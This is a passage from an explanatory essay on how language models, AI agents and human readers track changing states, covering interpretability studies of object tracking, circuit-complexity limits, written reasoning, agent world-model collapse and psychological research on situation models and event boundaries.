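To find the parts of the model responsible for a put, Tang and colleagues swapped in the output of individual attention heads (the units that do the attending in each layer) from a text with different objects, and noted which swaps did most to change the probability of the right answer. They found four groups of heads that work in sequence:

- In the early layers, at the earlier mention of the box, heads pick up the order number of the object in that sentence.
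- In the middle layers, at the box number in the question, heads fetch this order number from the earlier mention.
- Also in the middle layers, heads at the final token collect it from the question.
- In the late layers, heads use it to attend to the object itself and raise its probability.

This is much the same lookup that Prakash and colleagues described. It works the same way for objects in the opening description and objects that arrive later, although its early stages use mostly different attention heads for the two.

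So a put seems to add a separate entry to be looked up, without merging it into a list of what the box now holds. CodeLlama's mistakes are consistent with this. After a single put, its first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but it named the full contents correctly only about 19% of the time. It tended to give the objects from either the description or the put, and rarely both.

### How a removal works

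A removal is harder to explain with a lookup, because the text still contains the sentence that put the object in the box. Tang and colleagues compared the model's score for an object with and without a sentence that removes it. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, perhaps because it made the task clearer, but it raised the removed object's score least, so that object dropped in the ranking. It also dropped, but by less, when the removal was from a different box than the one in the question.

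The researchers then looked for a tag that marks an object as removed. For every pair of an object and a box, they trained a probe to distinguish "never there", "there" and "removed". In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probe could read the right status at both the word "jar" and the box number, more accurately at the number. To see which of the two the model uses, they erased what the probe was reading, one layer at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in an early layer brought the jar back into the model's answer. Erasing it at the box number did not, and neither did several stronger edits there.

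The model's activations at the box number therefore contain good information about which object left which box, but the model doesn't use it. It uses a cruder tag on the object, which doesn't record the box. Word order probably contributes. In that sentence, a left-to-right model processes "jar" before "Box 2", so the activations at "jar" can reflect the box only if the model infers it from where the text last put the jar. The result might be different for a sentence that named the box first.

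This crude method does no harm in the standard task, where each object appears only once, so an object removed from its box is not in any other box. But it can fail if there are two pills, one in Box 0 and the other in Box 3 with a jar. After an instruction to remove the pill from Box 0, the model is asked what Box 3 contains. The lookup for Box 3 correctly leads to both the jar and the pill. But the tag on the word "pill" in the removal instruction makes "pill" a less likely answer for every box, so the model tends to say that Box 3 contains only the jar. Tang and colleagues could not trace how the tag reaches the answer.

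They wrote 300 examples of this kind and 300 of each of two other kinds. In one, the instruction is to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, and the question is about Box 3. In the other, a peach is removed from Box 1 and put in Box 0, and the question is about Box 0. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out and how often, in those cases, erasing the tag at the single most effective layer restored it.

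| | Left out, 13B | Left out, 70B | Restored, 13B | Restored, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't hold the object | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed and then put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

These results are the most persuasive part of the paper, because the researchers predicted the failures from the mechanism and then found them. The repair supports the explanation too, at least for the first two rows. In the third row, the model must also get the order of the removal and the put right, and erasing a tag doesn't help with that. The 50% for the larger model means little because it is based on only about three examples (1% of 300).

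The failure in the first row is the least clear-cut, because a person who is told to remove the hat from Box 0, and knows that it is in Box 3, may well assume that the speaker got the box wrong and wants the hat gone. The larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, did much better when objects came back. It also has the removal tag, but something in it usually overrides the tag when a later put contradicts it.

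### Models trained to follow swaps

Different results come from models that researchers trained specifically to track changes. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After every rearrangement, the model had to give the current order of the objects. (Li and Andreas had also worked on the beaker experiments of 2021.)

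There are several ways a transformer could do this. It could apply the rearrangements one by one in successive layers, but 100 rearrangements would then take about 100 layers. A quicker method relies on the fact that one can combine neighbouring rearrangements before knowing what they will apply to. "Swap the first two, then swap the last two" is itself a single rearrangement. Write h(t, l) for what the model holds at position t after layer l. Then each layer can join two stretches that the previous layer has already combined:

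h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

Each position holds the combined effect of two rearrangements after the first layer, four after the second, and eight after the third. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, since 2⁷ is 128.

Li and colleagues found that the trained models use something like the doubling method. With each layer, probes could read the correct order for exponentially longer sequences. The researchers also changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations over longer and longer stretches to see which ones mattered at each layer. In some models, the pattern matched the doubling method. Other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used something like the doubling method to choose among the rest. Even the order of the training data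 could affect which method a model learned. Models that relied on the odd-or-even shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences, and both kinds failed abruptly not far beyond the lengths they had trained on.

These models combine the changes in parallel and compute each state separately, rather than by revising the previous one. A probe on their final layers would still find the correct state after every rearrangement, before any question is asked, as it would if they kept a running update. Such a probe can show that the state is available at each step, but finding out how the model computed it takes an intervention.

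The training also required these models to output the state after each rearrangement. Training on ordinary text doesn't require this, which may be one reason Tang and colleagues found so little in models without the extra training. Another reason they offer is that the operations in their boxes task name the objects. If an operation names the peach and says where it goes, a model can find the peach by looking for the last operation that mentions it, whatever happened before. After a series of swaps between positions, the model has to combine the swaps because no single sentence gives the answer.

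The difference in tasks may also explain why Dai and Fan's results with Gemma-4 support the opposite conclusion. Their task required combining swaps. When they transplanted activations from a sentence that was identical in two histories, the model's answers shifted towards the other history, so those activations must have carried information about the preceding swap. The same model may well build up partial results when a task needs them and otherwise rely on lookups, though nobody has shown this in a single model with both tasks.

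### A limit on what a fixed number of layers can do

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to have trouble with long sequences of changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) defines the problem in the usual way, with a finite set of changes, a rule for combining any two of them into one, and a change that does nothing. State tracking then means combining a whole sequence of changes into one, which mathematicians call the word problem.

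How hard this is depends on the changes. If each change simply sets an object's location, the object is wherever the last change put it. Rearranging three objects is harder, but Li and colleagues explain that it can still be reduced to counting, with one count tracking whether the number of swaps is odd or even and a second that restarts after every three. Rearranging five or more objects can't be reduced to counting in this way. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. In such circuits, each doubling of the input adds a fixed number of layers, as in the doubling method.

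A transformer has the same number of layers however long the text is. William Merrill and colleagues showed that this confines a single pass through the model, if its numbers have limited precision, to a class called TC⁰. This class contains what circuits of fixed depth can compute when their gates are able to count their inputs. The argument then runs as follows:

1. One pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰.
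2. Tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is as hard as anything in NC¹.
3. TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.
4. So no transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of rearrangements in one pass.

The third step assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this assumption as widely believed but unproven, and *Applicative theories can count*, a logic paper from November 2026, still lists it as open. Wide belief is weaker support than it used to be. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another standard assumption about the difficulty of computation. He also reports that both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture that certain algebraic problems have no small circuits. Neither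 result bears directly on TC⁰ and NC¹. If the two classes are equal, the argument above fails, although a transformer would still have to learn the method in training.

Even if the assumption is true, the limit concerns sequences of unbounded length, so it has little to do with the mistakes models actually make. If each doubling took one layer, the doubling method could combine about a thousand changes in ten layers, and large models have many more layers than that. Yet Gemma-4 began to misplace objects after only three or four swaps when it had to answer immediately, so having too few layers can't be the reason. More likely, the model never learned an efficient method for this task, or learned one that it applies unreliably.

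### Carrying the state in writing

Written reasoning gets round the limit by turning one long computation into many short ones. Suppose five cups stand in the order A B C D E, and a text describes three swaps. A model that reasons can write down the order after each:

- Swap the first and third: C B A D E
- Swap the second and third: C A B D E
- Swap the first and fifth: E A B D C

The model needs only the previous line and one swap to write each line. Every new token also goes through all the layers, and the model can attend to the earlier lines as it computes that token. The total sequential computation therefore grows with the length of the reasoning, although the number of layers stays the same. This is a running update in the full sense, since the model computes each state from the one before, and it keeps the state in the text rather than in a hidden store.

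Written reasoning helps only if it is long enough. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a model whose written reasoning stays below a certain length is still confined to TC⁰. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) has a related result for models whose numbers have a fixed precision. If such a model is built only from gated attention, a variant of ordinary attention, it needs to write an amount of text that grows as a power of a list's length to tell whether a long list contains an odd or even number of ones. The model has to write out enough intermediate states, so a short note such as "I have made the changes" would not help.

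Tang and colleagues suggest a second benefit of writing out the state. In their experiments, the accurate information about which object had left which box weakened as more operations followed, while the cruder tag on the object stayed about as strong. Writing out the state at intervals lets the model look back over only a short stretch, where the accurate information may still be strong enough. They did not test this, but it would explain why reasoning helps with sequences far too short for the depth limit to matter.

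A written state can be wrong, and later steps will build on the error. If the model writes C B A E D on the first line, every following line will have D and E the wrong way round unless the model goes back to the original swaps. Reconstruction avoids this because an error in one answer doesn't carry over to the next.

### From boxes to agents

An agent that reconstructs the state when needed can do as well as one that updates it as events happen, as long as the record still contains every relevant action. It also avoids tracking many details that will never matter. But it has to get the answer right again each time, and in a long run the relevant commands may be far apart and mixed with others that look similar.

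A running update that exists only in the model's activations can be lost when the harness shortens the record. Suppose the harness deletes the command that moved a file. The model then computes its activations from the remaining text, so they no longer contain information about the move unless that text states it somewhere else. A state the agent has tracked survives only if the agent wrote it down in a part of the record that the harness keeps. Some harnesses also delete earlier reasoning, which would remove any states written there.

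The boxes results may not apply to current agents. CodeLlama and Llama-3.1 are old models, and they answered without reasoning. The results also depended on the prompt. With two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents of a box 91% of the time after one operation and 57% after seven, far above its scores without them. In CodeLlama, worked examples largely eliminated some of the side effects of a removal on objects in neighbouring boxes, which suggests that they may change the mechanism itself. An agent's prompt differs further because it contains long instructions and tool descriptions.

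The order of the text also differs, and this may matter most. In the boxes task, the question comes last, so the model can't know which box to follow while it processes the operations. Tang and colleagues' argument that the model doesn't track the queried box through the text depends on this order. An agent gets its task first, so if a user asks it to edit the settings file, the model can single out that file from the beginning and may well update its location at each step while ignoring the rest. A simple test would be to put the question before the operations in the boxes task.

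File systems also contain both kinds of change. The command `mv app/settings.yaml config` names the file and its destination, so an agent can find the file by looking up the last command that mentions it. Then renaming the folder `config` to `conf` changes the path of every file inside it without naming any of them. The agent has to combine the two commands to get the new path of the settings file. If it looks up only the last command that mentions the file, it will get `config/settings.yaml`, which no longer exists.

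The three failures can also be tested in agents. Software projects often have many files with the same name, such as a `README.md` in every folder, so one test is whether an agent that deletes one of them still acts as if the others exist. The other two can be tested when an agent deletes a file and later creates it again, and when it tries to delete a file from the wrong folder and gets an error. The error message helps the agent more than the boxes text helped CodeLlama. An agent that lists the folder before it acts would pass all three tests without any tracking, so the informative cases are those in which it acts on the record alone.

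## The cost of updating and the limits on how much is tracked

Updating a mental model as things change takes work at every change, while reconstructing the situation on demand can wait until a question comes up. So if readers keep a running model of a story, they should slow down at sentences that change the situation, even when nobody asks about it. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s and found that readers do slow down, but also leave much untracked.

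### What readers keep up to date

Much of this work starts from the event-indexing model, which Zwaan, Langston and Graesser (1995), in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension*, proposed and tested. The model treats events as the building blocks of a reader's situation model and connects them in memory along five dimensions:

- time: when the event happens
- space: where it happens
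- protagonist: who is involved
- causality: how it follows from earlier events
- intentionality: which goal it serves

Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, describe how updating would work. A reader builds a small model of each clause and then links it to the model of the story so far. The more dimensions the new event shares with the relevant part of that earlier model, the easier the link. In their example, Peter takes an elevator to the fifth floor to find out what his professor thinks of his draft. When Peter then knocks on the professor's door, the person and the goal are the same and no time has been skipped, so the sentence should be easy. In its simplest form, the prediction for reading time is

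T = a + b · n

where n is the number of dimensions on which the sentence departs from the story so far, a is the reading time when nothing departs, and b is the cost of each change. The 1995 model gave every dimension the same weight, which Zwaan and Radvansky call a relatively simplistic assumption.

A later experiment with 48 students in Germany measured this effect. Each story contained a target sentence that was the same in every version. In one story, the sentence described Paul standing in the garden in the last daylight and looking around, satisfied. Depending on the version, the passage before it was about Paul or Frieda, ended at noon or in the evening, and took place in the garden or in the house. The students took 164 milliseconds per syllable when person, time and place all stayed the same, 220 with one shift, 231 with two and 248 with three. Reading slowed with each additional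 shift, but the first accounted for two thirds of the total slowdown. Changes of person and time had reliable effects, while the effect of a change of place was less certain.

Other experiments, published in 1996 and summarized by Zwaan (2013), varied only the size of a jump in time. Readers took longer to read a sentence that jumped ahead by an hour than one that jumped ahead by a moment. Earlier information was less accessible to them after the longer jump. They also connected events an hour apart less strongly in long-term memory than events a moment apart.

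A third version of the stories jumped ahead by a day. In a story about a reception, for example, the guests would still be there an hour later but not a day later. Zwaan and Radvansky report that readers recognised words from before the jump more slowly in both cases, with no reliable difference between an hour and a day. So even a gap within a scene slowed recognition, though it should have had little effect if readers updated only when a scene ended. This result also bears on event segmentation theory.

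Readers are much less thorough about space. People who have memorised a map of a building, and then read about someone walking through it, respond fastest to objects in the room where that person is. But there is no strong evidence that readers spontaneously keep track of locations without memorising a map first, and they read much more slowly when told to do so. An exception is a location that may have consequences. In one set of stories, readers recognised the word "pushpin" faster when the story made it possible for a character to step on one, even before she did.

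When an agent moves a file, the protagonist and usually the goal stay the same, and only the location changes. Readers are least likely to track this kind of change unless they can see why it matters. An agent that tracked only the few locations it expected to need later would therefore be behaving much like a reader. It would go wrong only if it misjudged which locations it would need.

### A cracked acorn and a whole one

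In 1998, Zwaan and Radvansky knew of no research on what happens when an object in a story changes its characteristics. Hindy, Altmann and colleagues (2012) studied this using brain imaging in *The Effect of Object State-Changes on Event Processing*. A reader who learns that a squirrel will crack an acorn has to represent the acorn as both whole and cracked, though it can't be both at the same time. If these representations compete, the reader's brain should show signs of conflict that are absent when the squirrel only sniffs the acorn.

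Hindy and colleagues used the Stroop task to find where each person's brain responds to conflict. In this task, people name the colour a word is printed in, which is harder when the word names another colour. Participants took 706 milliseconds on such words and 656 on neutral ones. Within a region of the left frontal cortex, the researchers picked the 50 small volumes that responded most to this conflict in each person, then measured activity in them while the person read pairs of sentences.

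They ran two experiments with 16 people each. In the first, the object stayed the same and the action varied, as with cracking or sniffing the acorn. In the second, the action stayed the same and the object varied, as when a girl stomps on an egg or a penny. Other people had rated how much each object would change from 1 to 7, and gave the egg 6.20 and the penny 1.74. In both experiments, activity in the conflict-sensitive volumes rose with these ratings, but not with ratings of how easy the action was to picture. The change had no effect in two comparison regions, one sensitive to Stroop conflict but not to reading and the other sensitive to reading but not to conflict.

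The effect is consistent but small. Across individual sentences, the ratings correlated with activity at 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second, so they accounted for about 2% and 6% of the variation. In the first experiment, the second sentence began with either "and then", so it referred to the cracked acorn, or "but first", so it referred to the whole one. Hindy and colleagues expected more activity after "but first", because the reader has to go back to the old state, but they did not find it.

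They interpret this as a sign that both states are active and interfere with each other, whichever one the reader needs. The data fit that interpretation, but a more substantial change may also give readers more to remember. Their main argument against this alternative is that earlier studies link the region to resolving interference rather than to holding information. The analysis also treated each six-second pair of sentences as a unit, so it can't show whether the conflict arose when the object changed or when the next sentence referred back to it.

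Eye movements give a better idea of the timing. In *Tracking Object-State Representations During Real-Time Language Comprehension by Native and Non-native Speakers*, people heard about someone chopping or weighing an onion while they looked at pictures of the object in different states. Their eyes moved towards the matching state as soon as they heard the word "onion", but not at the verb. They seem to have updated the onion's state during the sentence, although having both states in view may have encouraged this.

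### What could count as a cost in a transformer

A transformer that doesn't write out its reasoning has no equivalent of reading time, because every token goes through the same layers. Attention takes more computation as the text grows, but the increase depends on the number of earlier tokens, not on what they describe. A sentence saying that a file was moved therefore takes as much computation as a sentence of the same length, at the same point in the text, that describes no change. If updating is harder for the model, the difficulty has to show up in something other than the amount of computation.

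If a model can track only a limited amount, its accuracy should fall as the number of objects or changes grows. A drop in accuracy is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the model failed to register a change or registered it and later retrieved the wrong state.

Surprisal is another candidate, since it varies from word to word as reading time does. For a word to which the model gives probability p, it is

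surprisal = −log₂ p

so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. The trouble is that an important change can be quite predictable, and an unexpected word may change nothing. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the everyday objects in some stories with invented words such as "rint" and "kel". This made the stories between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁷ times less likely, which adds roughly 56 to 90 bits of surprisal per story. Yet the models' accuracy about where the objects were stayed within three percentage points of their accuracy on the ordinary stories. High surprisal therefore need not mean that tracking has become harder.

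A more useful comparison comes after the change, between the probabilities of the new and the old location:

D = log p(new location) − log p(old location)

If D is large, the model strongly favours the current location. If D is close to zero, the model rates the old location about as likely as the current one. This is probably the closest a model's output comes to the cracked and the whole acorn.

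With reasoning turned on, a model can use more computation on a harder update by writing more. The number of reasoning tokens after a change is therefore the closest counterpart to reading time, but it is a noisy measure, because a model may also write at length even after an easy update if it was trained to check its work.

### The same stories for people and models

Drożdż and Heilbron measured how much accuracy people and models lost on the same stories. In a typical story, Mia is tidying her room and puts a pen in a box. She notices a coin in a drawer, moves it to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box. The question might be where the coin is. The stories for people had four levels of complexity, from one object in one place to three objects moving among three places. Models also got a fifth level with four objects and four places.

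The researchers recruited 48 people, who had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Half of the questions were open and half offered a choice of two answers. Accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth on the open questions, and from 89.0% to 76.0% on the two-choice questions. Each figure excludes anyone who scored below 50% on that type of question, so the results slightly overstate human accuracy.

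A statistical model of both kinds of question put the odds ratio at 0.68 per level. This means that each added level multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.68, which is not the same as reducing accuracy by 32%. Starting from 87.2%, the calculation goes as follows:

- Level 1: 0.872 / 0.128 gives odds of 6.8 to 1, or 87%.
- Level 2: 6.8 × 0.68 gives odds of 4.6 to 1, or 82%.
- Level 3: 4.6 × 0.68 gives odds of 3.2 to 1, or 76%.
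- Level 4: 3.2 × 0.68 gives odds of 2.1 to 1, or 68%.

The result is slightly higher than the 65.0% that people actually scored on open questions, because the ratio also reflects the gentler decline on questions with two choices.

More complex stories are also longer, so people might have forgotten what they read first. To check this, the researchers asked about objects from different points in the same story. Questions about objects that came up later were not reliably easier, and the effect of complexity remained. This makes recency an unlikely explanation. It doesn't fully rule out length, because the more complex stories were all longer than the simple ones, whichever object the question was about.

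The two largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored close to 100% at every level. Smaller models lost accuracy as the stories became more complex, but the loss shrank as model size increased. On the two-choice test, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 lost 18 points and the 13-billion-parameter version lost 7. In the older Pythia family, average accuracy on this test rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million.

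That last result holds only for the two-choice test, where guessing gives 50%. On the open questions, the Pythia models did no better than chance, probably because nobody had trained them to answer questions. For models, the two-choice test compared the probabilities of two continuations, and some of the wrong ones are easy to reject. In one published example, a photo goes into a bag, and in the wrong continuation the character takes it out of a drawer that hadn't appeared in the story. A model that only assigned higher probability to words already in the story would get this right.

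The published examples are also easier than the boxes task because the object always ends up in the last place the story links it to. A model can find the answer in one sentence, whereas the full contents of a box may depend on several operations. This could explain why a small model does well on these stories when much larger ones had trouble with the boxes.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because people had to answer from memory. Still, the results show that the limit people run into on these stories is not inherent in the task. The large models scored too close to the maximum to tell whether they have a higher limit.

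### When an agent's notes go wrong

Agents have to act on the state as well as answer questions about it. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, built three simulated environments where they could compare an agent's account of the world with the truth after every step. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order. In GraphNav, it finds its way through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it calls tools that need the results of earlier calls.

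Song and Cai varied two properties of these tasks. State size is how much the agent has to keep track of, such as the number of rooms, containers and items. State dependency is the number of conditions that must hold before an action is possible. A door that needs both a key and a switch has a higher dependency than one that needs only a key.

At each step, the language model played three roles. As planner, it read structured notes on the state of the world and chose an action. As updater, it revised the notes to reflect the result. As checker, it looked for errors in the chosen action but could not change anything.

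Success fell steeply as the state grew, a pattern Song and Cai compare to water that changes little as it warms and then suddenly boils. In StatefulPuzzle, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with a state size of 5. With a size of 10, it did worse as the number of dependencies rose, and with 20 or more it always failed. Success in GraphNav depended more evenly on state size and the number of dependencies, and in ToolDAG the failures began earlier.

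To see what went wrong first, they defined two failure times:

τ_W = the first step at which the average agreement between the notes and the true state, over the last h steps, is below one half

τ_A = the first step at which the agent attempts an action that is impossible in the true state

Across the three environments and two models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini), the notes failed before the action in 71% to 78% of the runs compared. Both failed at the same step in 22% to 26%, and the action failed first in at most 3%. The notes failed a median of two steps before the action. For Claude Haiku in StatefulPuzzle, average agreement fell from 84% three steps before the first impossible action to 68%, 51% and then 39% at the action itself.

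This order supports only limited conclusions. The "world model" that failed consists of written notes, so the result doesn't directly show what happened in the model's activations. And since the planner chose its actions from these notes, bad notes should lead to bad actions. The comparison also covers only failed runs near the steep drop in which both failures occurred. It therefore leaves out the clearest cases of an action failing first, where an agent attempted an impossible action while its notes stayed mostly correct, because those runs had no τ_W to compare.

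A median lead of two steps means that in at least half of the runs, the notes had failed at least two steps before the impossible action. With GPT-4o mini in StatefulPuzzle, however, average agreement two steps before that action was still 73%. Both figures can be right only if the notes in the remaining runs were nearly perfect or if notes that had failed often recovered for a while.

The steep drop is also weaker evidence than it looks. Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle for their main experiments after a pilot study whose criteria included a drop in success of at least 20 points between neighbouring levels of dependency. No other candidate met all the criteria. The other two environments also showed a marked decline, but the main grid doubled the state size at each step, from 5 to 40, which can make a fairly gradual decline look abrupt. A finer scan in StatefulPuzzle, at the lowest dependency,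 put the critical size for Claude Haiku at about 14.

A gradual build-up of errors can also cause a steep drop, without any abrupt change like boiling, although Song and Cai argue that it would produce a smooth decline. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p and any error ruins the run. Its chance of completing 40 steps is p⁴⁰, which is 67% when p is 0.99, 13% when p is 0.95 and 1.5% when p is 0.90. A modest loss of accuracy at each step, as the state gets larger, is therefore enough to turn an agent that usually succeeds into one that almost always fails.

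Song and Cai's estimates don't support their conclusion that stronger models can handle a larger state before they fail. The critical state size was 18.9 for GPT-4o mini but only 15.6 for the larger GPT-4o, 14.0 for the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, and 9.8 for Llama 3 70B. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the numbers are of little use for current agents. The finding that an agent's notes can deteriorate for several steps while its actions still look valid is more likely to apply to newer agents.

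### Errors over long runs

A large state is one source of difficulty and a large number of updates is another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the second by making the state a single number. They gave models a dictionary that assigned an integer between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its value and added it to a running total:

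Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D[kₜ]

Here S is the total, k is the word and D is the dictionary. Every turn required only one lookup and one addition, because the model's previous total was in the conversation. The model didn't have to plan, or to know anything that wasn't in the prompt.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even when both started out almost perfect.

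The same arithmetic as before explains why small differences matter so much. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half, H is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 steps when p is 0.999. This increase in p of less than one percentage point barely shows on a test of single steps, but it makes H ten times as long.

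In fact, the models' accuracy p fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations, that the context got longer and that the models were influenced by their own earlier mistakes, which the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations turned out to be right. With an error-free history, smaller models were still worse at turn 100 than at the start, while very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect. But the more errors the researchers put into the history, the worse all of these models did, and larger size did not help. Carrying forward a wrong total does not explain this, because an answer counted as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Sinha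 and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another mistake.

This effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their answers did not remove it completely. The Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier totals, so they presumably added up the values from the beginning each time. If so, they avoided their old mistakes by reconstructing the state when they needed it instead of updating it as they went.

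An agent can recompute a sum from a list of words, but if it has overwritten the wrong file, the mistake has changed the world as well as the record, and the agent has to account for it from then on. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including household tasks in a text-based simulation and online shopping.

They then gave models many words at once and looked for the most words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model they tested managed more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These figures measure how long a model can keep adding correctly more than how well it tracks changes. The order of additions doesn't matter, so a model can add the numbers in groups, and with only one total to maintain, it can't confuse one object with another.

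METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and measures the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. Sinha and colleagues cite its finding that this length was doubling every seven months on software tasks. If a model never corrects an error, as the formula above assumes, each doubling would require it to roughly halve its error rate per step. But an agent working on software can reread a file or run a test whenever it is unsure, so it may complete a long task by often correcting its picture of the world rather than by keeping an accurate one throughout.

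## Event boundaries in readers, models and long agent runs

People following a long story divide it into events and concentrate on the current one, keeping the rest less available. Zacks, Speer and colleagues (2007), in *Event Perception*, proposed event segmentation theory to explain how they do this. The theory covers goal-directed human activities that last from a few seconds to tens of minutes, such as eating breakfast, whether people watch them or read about them.

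### A model that stays stable until it fails

According to the theory, an observer constantly predicts what will happen next. The predictions draw on an event model, a representation in working memory of what is going on now. Most of the time, new perceptions don't alter this model, so it survives distractions and blocked views. But if the predictions suddenly get worse, the observer discards the model and builds a new one from current perceptions and general knowledge of how such events go. With m for the event model, e for the prediction error and θ for a threshold:

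mₜ = mₜ₋₁, if eₜ ≤ θ

mₜ = a newly built model, if eₜ > θ

Zacks and colleagues give the example of watching a man wash dishes. While he is scraping plates, an observer can easily predict that he will scrape another. After the last plate, his movements and goal no longer indicate what he will do next. The observer's prediction error rises, and they replace their mental model of the event and feel that one event has ended and another has begun. Zacks and colleagues assume that people do this on several timescales at once, with a small, brief error at the end of each plate and a larger one when the washing-up is over.

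Prediction error now seems unlikely to be the only trigger for event boundaries. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, a brain-imaging study, cites an earlier comparison of two computer models, one that updated when its predictions were wrong and one that updated when it was uncertain what would come next. The model that updated on uncertainty produced boundaries closer to those that people marked. In the imaging study, 45 people watched four videos of everyday activities, and each kind of boundary coincided with its own changes in brain activity, so the brain may use both signals. Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025), in *Prediction error is out of context*, argue that the stability of the context matters more than prediction error in how people divide up their memories. Zacks accepts that the theory needs revision, according to *The main events*, an article from Washington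 University in St. Louis.

### Replacing all of the model or part of it

Suppose a reader learns that Lucy has strolled onto a sports field. The reader could add Lucy to their existing mental model of the scene and leave the rest unchanged. Psychologists call this incremental updating, and it is how the event-indexing model describes updating. Or the reader could build a new mental model of the whole scene, including the parts that are still the same. This is global updating, the only kind that event segmentation theory includes.

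Kurby and Zacks tested for both in 2012. People typed what they were thinking as they read a story, and later marked where one event ended and another began. Zacks, Bailey and Kurby (2018) report in *Global and Incremental Updating of Event Representations in Discourse* that readers tended to mention a feature of the situation, such as the place or the characters, when it had just changed. This fits incremental updating, but global updating would also produce it. The better evidence for global updating is that readers were more likely to mention unchanged features when a new event began. But what people write down is an indirect measure, and the start of a new event may simply prompt a fuller description.

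Later studies measured how fast readers recognised phrases about a character or a place. After one of these changed, readers slowed down most on phrases about it, but also somewhat on phrases about the other, which suggests a mixture of both kinds of updating. Older adults' responses fit purely global updating.

Readers probably update their event models both incrementally and globally, but it isn't settled when they do each. *Update Mechanisms in Event Models* (Su, 2026), a dissertation that Zacks supervised, reports two experiments in which readers updated globally within an event and incrementally at its end, the opposite of the original prediction. Within an event, a change in one feature also slowed readers on features that had stayed the same, but across a boundary it slowed them only on the relevant feature. Su suggests that readers can easily rebuild what they discard while an event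 continues, but must carry some things over when it ends. A month earlier, a conference poster from the same laboratory, *The Influence of Event Boundaries on Working Memory Updating* (Su, Cohn and colleagues, 2026), had reported preliminary data that leaned towards the original prediction of incremental updating within an event and global updating at its end.

This research suggests a test for agents, because global updating can cause errors about things that haven't changed. Suppose an agent finishes reorganising some files and starts to fix a bug. If it then makes more mistakes about files it never touched than it did just before the switch, it may be rebuilding its whole picture of the project. If it makes mistakes only about the files it moved, it more likely failed to update their locations.

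### What people lose at a boundary

If people replace their event model at a boundary, information from before it should be harder to access. Speer and Zacks (2005), in *Temporal changes as event boundaries*, tested this with jumps in time. In four experiments, readers perceived the jumps as event boundaries and were slower and less accurate at retrieving earlier information. Speer and Zacks note that the slower responses may only reflect the work of processing the jump. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain this way.

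Their finding also helps explain why, in the reception story, a jump of an hour slowed recognition about as much as a jump of a day. The theory can account for this result if readers treat the one-hour jump as a boundary in itself. But it then needs an independent criterion for what counts as a boundary, or it could explain almost any slowdown after the fact.

The best-known evidence comes from studies of people walking through doorways. Radvansky and Copeland (2006), in *Walking Through Doorways Causes Forgetting*, had people carry objects around a virtual building and found that they remembered the objects less well after entering a new room. Radvansky, Krawietz and Tamplin (2011) repeated the experiment with 55 people and smaller screens. Participants put down one coloured shape, picked up another and carried it to the next table, which was the same distance away whether it was across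 a large room or through a door. On the way, a name such as "red cube" appeared, and they had to say whether it was one of those two objects. The false names combined the colour of one object with the shape of the other.

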